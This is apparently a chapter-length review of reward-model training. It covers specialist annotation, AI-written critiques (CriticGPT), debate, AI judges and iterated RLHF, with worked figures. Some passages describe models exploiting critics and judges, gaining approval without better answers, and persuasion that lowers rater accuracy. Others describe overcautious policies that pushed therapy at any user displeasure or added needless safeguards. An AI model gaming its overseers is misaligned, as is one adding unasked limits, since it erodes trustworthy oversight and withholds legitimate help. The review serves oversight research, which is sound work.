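NVIDIA trained reward models on specialists' labels. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators for science and mathematics needed a relevant degree, those for code needed software engineering experience, and those for languages other than English had to be fluent. Three to five people judged each pair, and each wrote a short reason for their choice. They could search the internet but could not use language models.

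The specialists agreed closely with one another, scoring 0.894 for science and mathematics and 0.897 for code on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The general annotators were just as consistent on their own prompts, scoring 0.896. The researchers calculated these figures after keeping only the three most similar judgements for each pair and discarding pairs on which even those differed widely, so the figures overstate how often two specialists would agree.

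The researchers trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model on different parts of the data. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers a correct response to an incorrect one, and in its hard version, the incorrect response is longer or more heavily formatted. JudgeBench tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

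| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General annotators | 18,638 | 77.1 | 67.5 | 69.7 |
| Science and mathematics specialists | 4,918 | 78.4 | 70.1 | 68.9 |
| Code specialists | 8,857 | 73.5 | 52.2 | 72.0 |
| All three | 32,413 | 79.9 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| Fluent speakers of other languages | 8,063 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 69.4 |

The science and mathematics labels did about as well as nearly four times as many general ones. Expertise may not be the reason, because the prompts differed as well as the annotators. Adding both sets of specialist labels to the general ones raised accuracy by 2.8 points on RM-Bench and 4.0 on JudgeBench, but it also nearly doubled the number of pairs. The best results in the table are about five points above those for the best older dataset with the same language model. The larger gain in the abstract, about 10 points,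 is over earlier reward models built on other language models.

A reward model trained only on the code specialists' labels was barely better than chance on the hard version of RM-Bench. It was also worse at judging code than the model trained on science and mathematics labels, scoring 65.5% against 68.5% on RM-Bench's coding problems. The researchers suspect this was because their instructions asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark rewards only correctness. Hiring experienced programmers does not help with hidden bugs if the instructions lead them to give too much weight to presentation.

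Length was still a problem for the reward model trained on the combined general, science and code labels. It scored a concise correct response above a concise incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but above a long incorrect one only 59.8% of the time. For the model trained on other languages, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two groups of annotators worked for different vendors on different prompts, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

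Annotators' explanations would probably not have revealed this bias, because someone who trusts a response for sounding confident will probably write that it was more accurate. In the preceding NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% of the written reasons mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors related to sycophancy. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance worked, but annotators swayed by a confident tone could have produced the same low figures.

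Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a policy. Its score on Arena Hard rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the reward model trained on general, science and code labels, but only to 69.8 with the one trained on other languages. The reward model with the stronger length bias gave the larger improvement, but the answers were judged by a language model that may also favor longer ones. The researchers reported only the final policies, so their results do not show whether specialist labels delay the point at which further optimization lowers true quality.

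### Using experts where they can change the result

A small number of expert labels can easily get lost in a large dataset. Take the earlier example of ordinary raters who choose a persuasive wrong answer 60% of the time, and suppose that experts choose the correct answer 90% of the time. If experts provide a share f of the labels on such pairs, the correct answer wins

0.9f + 0.4(1 − f)

of the comparisons. This exceeds one half only if f is greater than 0.2.

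If 5,000 of 100,000 ordinary comparisons are of this kind, the developer needs more than 1,250 expert labels on similar pairs to change the outcome. If experts label randomly chosen pairs instead, only one in twenty of their labels will be relevant, so the developer needs more than 25,000. Giving each expert label more weight in training reduces both numbers, but the labels still have to cover the subjects that ordinary raters get wrong.

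Developers also have to check that the people they hire are competent and careful. Wen and colleagues hired 20 programmers and kept 10 after a trial round. They removed people who appeared to submit answers written by ChatGPT, and others who carelessly rejected programs after testing them with invalid input.

Time may matter as much as qualifications. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for the reading questions, so human readers could find the right answers. The evaluators who accepted so many wrong answers had three minutes. But the task-specific reward model was trained on judgments made without a time limit, and the policy trained against it still became more misleading. Wen and colleagues did not test evaluators of different ability or vary the time limit, so their results cannot show how much better evaluators or more time would help.

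Some disagreements will remain however much a developer pays for annotation. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, Liu and colleagues found that even trained annotators with detailed guidelines often met pairs that were too ambiguous or subjective to judge confidently. An expert's choice on such a pair may reflect only personal taste, and so may be no closer to the intended reward than a non-expert's.

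Experts also lose their advantage when a policy's work is too difficult for them to check in the time available. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code, but they accepted nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after training. With a more capable policy, the same budget may achieve more if some of it goes to tools or models that help experts find faults.

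## What rater assistance and AI-generated critique reduce

A critique is a written list of problems in a response. A developer can use model-written critiques in three places, and the critiques reduce different errors in each.

| Who uses the critique | What the labels then record | Errors it can reduce | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human rater, before choosing | What people prefer after reading the critique | Target error | The critic's consistent mistakes enter the labels |
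| The reward model, before scoring | The same as before | Capacity and estimation error | The policy can exploit the critic too |
| A model that labels in place of the rater | What that model prefers | Label noise, and estimation error through cheaper labels | A new label target with the model's own biases |

### Helping raters notice flaws

In an early test of critiques for human raters, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) fine-tuned language models to summarize one aspect of a passage and to criticize such summaries. Labelers then wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could, either unaided or with up to eight model-written critiques. Some summaries contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, which labelers found 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them.

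Labelers who read AI-generated critiques might also accept bad ones. To check this, the people who had planted the flaws judged the labelers' other criticisms. They considered 71% valid when labelers had help and 73% when labelers had none. With help, the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, although most of the additional criticisms across the experiment concerned minor errors.

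The critic had learned from the same pool of labelers it later helped, so it probably had little expertise that they lacked. It most likely helped by pointing out flaws they could recognize but had overlooked. That can reduce target error if most raters overlook the same flaw.

These labelers listed faults and rated single summaries rather than choosing between two responses. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with. With help, the labelers gave model-written summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, down from 5.6. A reward model learns only from differences between responses, so a critic that lowers every rating equally has no effect on it. A critique improves a comparison only when it reveals more about the worse response than about the better one.

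### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic model from the GPT-4 family. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer and comments on the problems in them. The researchers focused on Python code written by ChatGPT.

When a critic is trained with human feedback, the raters can make the same kinds of mistakes the critic is meant to help them avoid. They may not be able to tell whether an obscure complaint is correct, or may overlook a serious bug that the critique leaves out. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explain each one as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

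The same contractors then ranked three model-written critiques and their own explanation of the bug. Because they already knew about the bug, they could easily see which critiques had caught it. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used PPO to train the critic against it. In automated tests, critics whose training comparisons covered only unmodified code did far worse. The researchers suspect this was because raters agreed less often when they had no known bug to look for.

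Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more nitpicks and invented problems. To control this balance, the final system generates 28 candidate critiques for an answer and picks the one with the highest value of

reward model score + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus produces more complete critiques with more false alarms.

On natural errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. A contractor had already caught these errors during ChatGPT's training, so the test set leaves out errors that people missed. On code with inserted bugs, which were harder to find, contractors preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time. The human critics came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues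 think the human critics fell behind mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they did not know some of the specialized libraries.

Contractors also wrote critiques starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. These critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people working alone. The contractors often deleted comments but added them less often.

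The researchers also measured how often ordinary ChatGPT models of different sizes missed inserted bugs. They extended the trend and estimated that a model without the special training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to miss as few bugs as CriticGPT did without the candidate search. This estimate is for critics and doesn't show how much larger a reward model would have to be to match one trained on assisted labels. It is also a simple extrapolation, and it favors CriticGPT because CriticGPT had trained on the same kind of bug.

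### From better critiques to better labels

The most direct evidence that critiques can change labels comes from ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of these reviews, decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

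The two figures cover different samples. The 24% applies only to flawless-rated answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% applies to flawless-rated answers in general. If the critic flags 40% of flawless-rated answers, the critiques lead to lower ratings for 0.24 × 0.4 = 9.6% of them. If it flags 20%, the share is 4.8%, which is less than the 6% from a second look without critiques. There is also no answer key to confirm that the reviewers were right to lower the ratings.

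Critiques did not significantly improve accuracy in an experiment where the correct answer was known. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard competitive programming problem, without running the code. They suspect the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find a suitable pair but generated only one critique of each solution. They used an early critic without the candidate search, so a current one might do better. Still, this experiment is the one most like labelling a comparison, and a policy under heavy optimization also searches through many responses for ones that look right.

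Overall label accuracy can hide what a critic contributes. Suppose that in 20% of pairs the more attractive response has a hidden bug, and raters choose the correct response only 30% of the time. They choose correctly 90% of the time on the other pairs, so their overall accuracy is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 78%. Now suppose critiques raise accuracy to 60% on the pairs with hidden bugs but lower it to 84% on the others by inventing problems. Overall accuracy only rises to 79%, but most labels now favor the correct response on both kinds of pair, so the critiques have turned a target error into label noise.

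This works only if the invented problems don't follow a consistent pattern. In one published example, CriticGPT found a real security hole in a program that restricts access to files, but it also overstated the danger of opening files only for reading and of printing error messages. If a critic regularly exaggerates such risks and raters accept its critiques, the policy will learn to add unnecessary safeguards.

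McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones. They did not compare a policy trained on labels made with critiques to one trained on labels made without them, a test they call ideal but too expensive. Their evidence that critiques reduce overoptimization therefore depends on the assumption that catching more bugs leads to a better policy.

### Debate

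A critique presents only the case against a response, whereas in a debate two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. Human judges chose the correct one of two answers 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time with debate. When a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases, the judges were right 78% of the time.

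Khan and colleagues then used best-of-n sampling to make the arguments more persuasive and had a language model judge them. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. With a single adviser, the judge's accuracy is

½ × [share of correct advice accepted + (1 − share of wrong advice accepted)]

An adviser who persuades the judge every time lowers accuracy to 50%, where the labels carry no information. A policy that explains and defends its own responses is like this single adviser, so optimizing it for approval can make its raters less accurate. An opposing adviser gives the judge a way to resist persuasion.

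This experiment favored debate because the judges lacked only information, which the verified quotations supplied. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is true. Someone rating an assistant's response has a different problem, because they can usually read all of it but must judge whether it is right. Debate has helped less, and less consistently, when judges already have the relevant text.

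Judges' prior knowledge can also account for some of their apparent improvement, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded their answers before and after the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related subtopics, it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this second increase as a benefit that transfers, but the reported p-value of 1.0 gives no statistical support for that.

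### When assistance misleads the rater

The form of the assistance can matter as much as its accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten versions of the assistance showed raters different parts of this material. Raters relied too heavily on the assistant when they saw its explanations, verdicts and confidence scores. When they saw only search results and quotations, the assistant helped them where it was right and did not harm them where it was wrong.

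The researchers were most interested in the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which the AI had low confidence. On these, the AI alone was right 60.5% of the time and unaided people 71.3%. When people judged these sentences and the AI judged the rest, showing people the evidence raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. All of that gain came from the 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, so accuracy on them rose by about 14 points. As raters gained experience, however, the evidence stopped helping, and assistance that included more of the AI's own judgement became harmful.

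By this standard, an ordinary critique is risky assistance because it gives the rater a conclusion. A critique of a program could instead give an input on which the program fails, so that the rater can confirm the failure by running the program.

Access to evidence does not always help people catch a mostly reliable model's errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which was correct 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. They were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer. After their research, people in both groups had more confidence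 in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

In an earlier study by the same researchers, 192 people questioned a model in conversation and were then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Half had first read arguments for both possible answers. This group did better on the questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

If raters mostly defer to the critic, the developer is paying people for labels that mostly reflect the AI's judgment. To check for this, the developer can slip critiques with known false claims into the labelling work and count how often raters accept those claims.

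Assistants can also adapt to their audience. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models tended to defend the position that suited the judge's persona rather than the one they had favored beforehand. When debaters spoke in turn, the second had a significant advantage. Models were more persuasive when they argued for their earlier position, but their arguments against it scored higher for quality, especially clarity and relevance. A critic should therefore have no information about the rater's views, and the order of arguments should be random. Raters who judge critiques by their clarity may also pick the wrong ones.

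### Critiques as input to the reward model

Adding the critique to the reward model's input, alongside the prompt and response, can reduce capacity error without changing the raters' labels. A small model may be unable to trace a program's logic but still able to use the comment "fails on an empty list" when it scores the response.

Giving the reward model critiques can also reduce estimation error. Suppose a dataset has 40 comparisons in each of 20 programming languages. Without critiques, the reward model has to learn what a bug looks like in each language from 40 comparisons. With critiques, it can learn from all 800 comparisons that responses with serious reported bugs tend to lose. The chance variation in an observed win rate falls from about 8 percentage points to about 2.

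Target error remains when only the reward model sees the critiques. If unaided raters choose the attractive program with the hidden bug 60% of the time, the reward model learns to disregard even accurate reports of such bugs. To correct this, the developer has to show the critiques to the raters too.

Critiques can make up for a smaller reward model, according to *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024). The researchers trained reward models from 7- and 35-billion-parameter language models on comparisons that included critiques from various models. The table shows accuracy in percent on the four parts of RewardBench and on another test set, PandaLM.

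| Reward model and source of critiques | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | PandaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, no critiques | 20.1 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 25.1 |
| 7 billion, LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.7 | 49.3 | 38.8 | 43.1 | 39.8 |
| 7 billion, GPT-4 Turbo | 24.5 | 70.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 | 42.1 |
| 35 billion, no critiques | 24.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 71.8 | 36.8 |

With critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, the smaller reward model beat the larger one without critiques on four of the five sets and nearly equalled it on the fifth, but critiques from the weak 7-billion-parameter chat model lowered its accuracy on three sets. The critic's quality therefore matters, and using a strong critic moves much of the computation from the reward model to the critic. The scores warrant caution because several are far below the 50% that guessing would achieve on RewardBench's pairs. The results also don't show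 how the reward models perform under optimization.

A reward model should still take the response itself as input, because critic models do not mention every flaw they can detect. Saunders and colleagues used one model to choose the best of several summaries, either by its estimate of whether each contained a flaw or by the severity of its written critiques. The estimates led to better choices, and larger models did not close the gap. Critiques can also catch flaws that direct scores miss. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to classify code as tampered with or not. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught about 54% of the inserted bugs.

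Newer reward models, such as DeepSeek-GRM, often write the critique themselves. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes several such models and notes that critiques can also explain scores and suggest improvements. But comparisons are a weak signal for training a critic because each label records only which response won. A worthless critique therefore gets full credit half of the time by chance. *ReflectRM* (2026) addresses this by also training the model to compare two critiques of the same responses and judge which is more accurate, fair and insightful.

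Another approach is to learn from critiques that people wrote. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses the reasons that annotators gave in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. To measure how well a model's critique matches them, a language model turns each annotator's feedback into a checklist and pairs its items with the critique's claims. The score is

F1 = 2 × matches / (claims in the critique + items on the checklist)

If a critique makes six claims and three of them match items on a four-item checklist, it scores 2 × 3 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. This measure can reveal when a model picks the right response for reasons no annotator gave. But a high score shows only that the model's reasons match the annotators', and a critique loses points for mentioning a bug they overlooked.

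### Labels from an AI judge

A model can also label comparisons on its own, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. It became widely known through work on Constitutional AI in 2022, in which a model judged responses against written principles. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that training now relies substantially on labels from human experts, ratings from language models, or both in fields where a program cannot check the answer.

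AI labels can be more accurate than ordinary human labels. Jain and colleagues sampled their fact-checking model 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict, which was right 87.7% of the time. Unaided individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people was right 80.6% of the time. The model was trained for the task and could use a search engine, so the result may not extend to matters of taste.

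As with DeepSeek-GRM, repeated sampling does not remove a judge's consistent mistakes. The reported percentages imply that the fact-checking model was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of these errors were among the 280 low-confidence sentences. On the other 125 or so, more than 62% of its samples agreed on the wrong verdict, so more samples would rarely have helped. If the policy learns to produce such sentences, it will receive undeserved reward for them.

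*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists several known biases of AI judges, including favoring a response for its position, its length or its agreement with a stated view. Judges also favor their own outputs because these are more familiar to them. The effect on the reward model depends on the bias. If a judge picks the first response regardless of quality in 20% of pairs and the order is random, about half of those labels are wrong. This is 10% label noise, which the developer can offset with about 1.6 times as many labels. Judging each pair in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did, also removes most of it. A judge that prefers longer responses picks the same one in either order, so this bias becomes target error.

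The most dangerous biases and blind spots in a judge are those it shares with the policy. Suppose 20% of the policy's factual claims are false, and a judge whose errors are unrelated to the policy's accepts a tenth of them. The false claims it accepts are then 2% of all claims. A judge from the same pretrained model may have the same errors as the policy on half of the false claims. If it accepts all of that half and a tenth of the rest, the false claims it accepts are 11% of all claims. An accuracy test on other models' responses could miss this difference, so the developer should test the judge on the policy's own responses against trusted labels and compare it with a judge from another model family.

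A policy can also change how lenient a judge is. *Beyond Accuracy* separates an AI overseer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from its threshold for approving an answer. Showing the overseer a record of the steps behind a recommendation shifted the threshold, even though answer quality was the same. A policy that learns which kinds of record lower the threshold can gain approval without improving its answers.

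A critic can help an AI judge only under certain conditions. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model propose solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles and defend them to a weaker judge. They then added a critic, a second copy of the strong model that could agree or disagree with the solution. They measured the judge's accuracy by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

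| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge often repeated the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also involved the most capable models.

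Where the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and its rate of rejecting correct ones barely changed. Accepting fewer wrong solutions helps training more than rejecting fewer correct ones would, because every accepted mistake rewards the policy for a fault. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique provides most of the benefit with less computation.

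Other experiments with AI judges have given conflicting results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that weaker AI judges did not correct their judgments through debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges with assigned personas were right about COVID-19 claims 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

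Before adopting critiques, a developer can run the two checks that Elasky and colleagues propose, which test whether the critic recognizes correct answers better than the judge does and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Both checks are easiest in code and logic, where a program can determine which answers are correct and could often provide the reward as well. Elasky and colleagues consider it an open question whether the same conditions hold in fields without such a program. They measured only label accuracy, so the effect of critic-assisted AI labels on overoptimization is still unknown.

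## What repeated labelling of the current policy's outputs reduces

Better raters and critiques improve the judgement of each response, but the labelled responses may still differ from those the optimized policy produces. Repeated labelling, usually called iterated or online RLHF, collects new comparisons of the policy's responses as the policy changes. This mainly improves coverage, which reduces estimation error on the responses the policy now produces.

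### The loop

1. Train a reward model on the comparisons collected so far.
2. Optimize a policy against it.
3. Sample pairs of responses from the optimized policy.
4. Have raters label the pairs.
5. Retrain the reward model with the new comparisons and start again.

Suppose only a few of the initial policy's responses contain numbered lists, mostly in answers to practical questions, where raters like them. The reward model learns to reward lists in general, and the optimized policy then writes even condolence letters as lists. In the next round, raters compare two condolence letters, one with a list and one without, and choose the one without. The first dataset contained almost no such comparisons, and labelling more of the initial policy's responses would have added very few.

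This form of the loop comes from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies roughly weekly for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest policies and chose between two responses at each turn. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, developers of production systems now rarely run RLHF as a single pass and instead keep updating the preference data and reward models.

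### Poor calibration among high-scoring responses

Bai and colleagues adopted the loop because their reward models became less reliable at high scores. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the models were well calibrated, meaning their predicted preference rates matched the crowdworkers' choices. But among pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

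They give three reasons for the fall: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores. New labels on high-scoring responses directly address only the lack of data. Telling sophisticated responses apart may require a more capable reward model, and some close pairs will be difficult for any judge.

In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each, optimized a policy against one model and scored its responses with the other. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. This divergence is a sign of overoptimization, but the test can't detect errors that both reward models share.

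Comparison data can also lack the best responses because of how developers collect it. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful of two responses, which then became part of the conversation. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid and few sophisticated answers to harmful requests. Earlier in the project, policies trained on such data recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range in the comparisons, while their helpfulness scores were well within the range for helpfulness. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

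### Fresh coverage or just more data

Each round of the loop adds comparisons, so the policy could improve because of the amount of data rather than its source. Bai and colleagues controlled for this by training two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and equal amounts of reward model data. One dataset had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of responses from the initial policy. The other had about 15,000 of these, 15,000 comparisons of responses that an earlier reward model had selected by best-of-n, and 15,000 from policies trained in the loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed dataset.

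This is good evidence that the source of the responses matters, although the runs differed in two other ways. Each policy trained partly on prompts from its own comparison dataset, and the researchers suspect that the quality of their crowdworkers improved during the project, which would make the later labels more accurate. The experiment also cannot show a reduction in target error, because crowdworkers both labelled the data and judged the final results. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons.

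Some overoptimization remained, as crowdworkers' preference for the policies from the loop was still weaker than the reward model predicted. Much of the difference arose because the policy wrote only one response during training, at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, but wrote its side of the whole conversation in the crowdworkers' tests. Good coverage therefore requires labels on the situations that a policy creates for itself as well as on its individual responses.

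### How much k rounds should add

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit of repeating the loop. In a single round, a policy at distance d from the initial policy, where d is the square root of the KL distance, has a gold score of d(α − β log d). Now divide the same distance into k rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model. One round covers d/k and gains

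(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = (d/k)(α − β log d + β log k)

Adding up k such rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term, the benefit of the loop, is larger for policies that move further from the initial policy and for reward models with a larger β, which suffer most from overoptimization. Gao and colleagues point out that the loop doesn't change the losses represented by α, such as selection for noise.

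A developer can also use the new reward models to optimize further. If the developer stops every round at its own peak, where the gain is βe^(α/β − 1), k rounds gain

kβe^(α/β − 1)

so the total grows in proportion to k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, as in the earlier example, the formulas give these gold scores:

| Rounds | Score at a fixed total distance of 2.7 | Total distance if each round stops at its peak | Score there |
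|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 5.4 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 10.9 | 5.44 |
| 8 | 4.19 | 21.7 | 10.87 |

A single round that went to a distance of 10.9 would end with a score of −2.10, well below the initial policy, while four rounds covering the same distance reach 5.44.

One of the prediction's two assumptions is that α and β stay constant. This requires each retrained reward model to be as useful near the current policy as the first was near the initial policy, and the policy to have as much room left to improve. The accuracy of Anthropic's final reward model casts some doubt on this. On held-out comparisons, it was 74% for responses from the initial policy, 70% for those selected by best-of-n and 67% for those from the loop. The later responses were harder to tell apart even though the model had trained on all three kinds.

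The other assumption is that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues base it on their observation that KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root grows at a roughly constant rate. Distances add up if every round pushes the policy in the same direction. But if the second round removes the numbered lists that the first one introduced, the policy ends up closer to its starting point than the sum of the two distances.

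The formula implies that splitting a fixed distance into more rounds always helps, but the formula probably fails at very short distances. Gao and colleagues therefore expect the result to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, which they did not determine.

### Four rounds in practice

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop with a gold reward model in place of raters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the trained reward models 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and PPO then optimized the policy for 6,000 steps. The researchers repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. They varied three parts of the loop:

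| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Newest round only; a sample from all rounds of the same size; all rounds pooled | Pooling was best, and the sample was slightly better than the newest round only |
| Reward given to the policy | Newest reward model; mean or lowest score across rounds; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with 70 million parameters |
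| Starting point of the policy | Initial policy; last round's policy; a point in between | Restarting from the initial policy was the most robust |

With pooled data and a restart in every round, the gap between the trained reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. For most methods, the gains diminished after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. Average scores did not show the full mismatch. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two models' scores, the mismatch grew again at high KL distances in every round, most rapidly in the first.

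The largest benefit was preventing the gold score from collapsing. Beyond a KL distance of about 200, the single-round policy's gold score fell below zero, which is the initial policy's score in Gao and colleagues' convention. Policies that restarted in each round still had positive scores under all three ways of choosing the data.

Pooling had its clearest advantage at KL distances between 50 and 200, but it added more data as well as fresh coverage. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, while the others had 1,000. The threshold that Gao and colleagues observed, about 2,000 comparisons, lies between these two amounts. A fair control would have used 4,000 comparisons from the initial policy.

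The reward models trained only on the newest comparisons better isolate the effect of coverage from that of dataset size. They had no more data in the fourth round than in the first, yet their policies did substantially better and did not collapse. This result agrees with Anthropic's equal-size experiment, but it comes from only four seeds.

The larger reward models did better throughout, though both sizes were tiny by current standards. Increasing the size to 160 million parameters helped most when the reward was the mean or the lowest score across rounds, and by the fourth round these methods performed almost as well as pooling.

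### Why an overoptimized policy is hard to rescue

Continuing from the latest policy worked worst in the experiment, although it keeps the previous round's progress, which restarting discards. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses become less varied. If a policy gives nearly the same response every time, raters have little to compare and reinforcement learning has few alternatives to make more likely.

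Starting each round from a policy between the previous round's starting point and its final policy gave steady improvement on average, and more with the larger reward model, but it did not recover the runs that had overoptimized most severely. Bai and colleagues were also concerned about falling entropy, and gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training. This kept the data more varied and let crowdworkers compare versions directly, which can help a developer find the point where further training stops helping.

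A policy can also fail to produce the most informative responses. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that online RLHF usually relies on the policy's randomness for variety and calls this inefficient. If a much better style of answer has a probability of one in a million, 20,000 sampled responses will almost certainly not include it, so raters will not be able to prefer it.

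The plateau after three rounds does not refute the prediction of growth in proportion to k, because the best variant restarted each round and so distances did not add up. With restarts and constant coefficients, later rounds would bring no gain, since each would repeat the first. The gains Wolf and colleagues observed must therefore have come from better reward models, and the plateau shows diminishing returns on those improvements. The variant that continued from the last policy is closer to the formula's setup, but it trained for a fixed number of steps and went past its peak gold score. A proper test of the prediction would stop each round at that peak and continue from there.

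### Using existing responses instead

Collecting new labels in every round is slow and expensive, so developers also try to get more from offline data, which consists of comparisons collected earlier or responses from other models. Ackermann and colleagues reweighted old comparisons toward the current policy and reached a higher final reward than with ordinary PPO training, without new labels. Reweighting can replace repeated labelling only while the policy remains close to the labelled data.

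Responses from stronger models can show what a very good answer looks like before the policy can write one, but a reward model may learn the other model's style instead of the quality of its answers. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) added 5,000 responses from other models to 5,000 from the current policy, and this did not help an ordinary reward model guide the policy. They note that other projects have trained successfully on such data using up to 20 million samples. Together with the two equal-size comparisons above, this suggests that fresh responses from the current policy are more useful per label, and that offline data is needed in much larger amounts.

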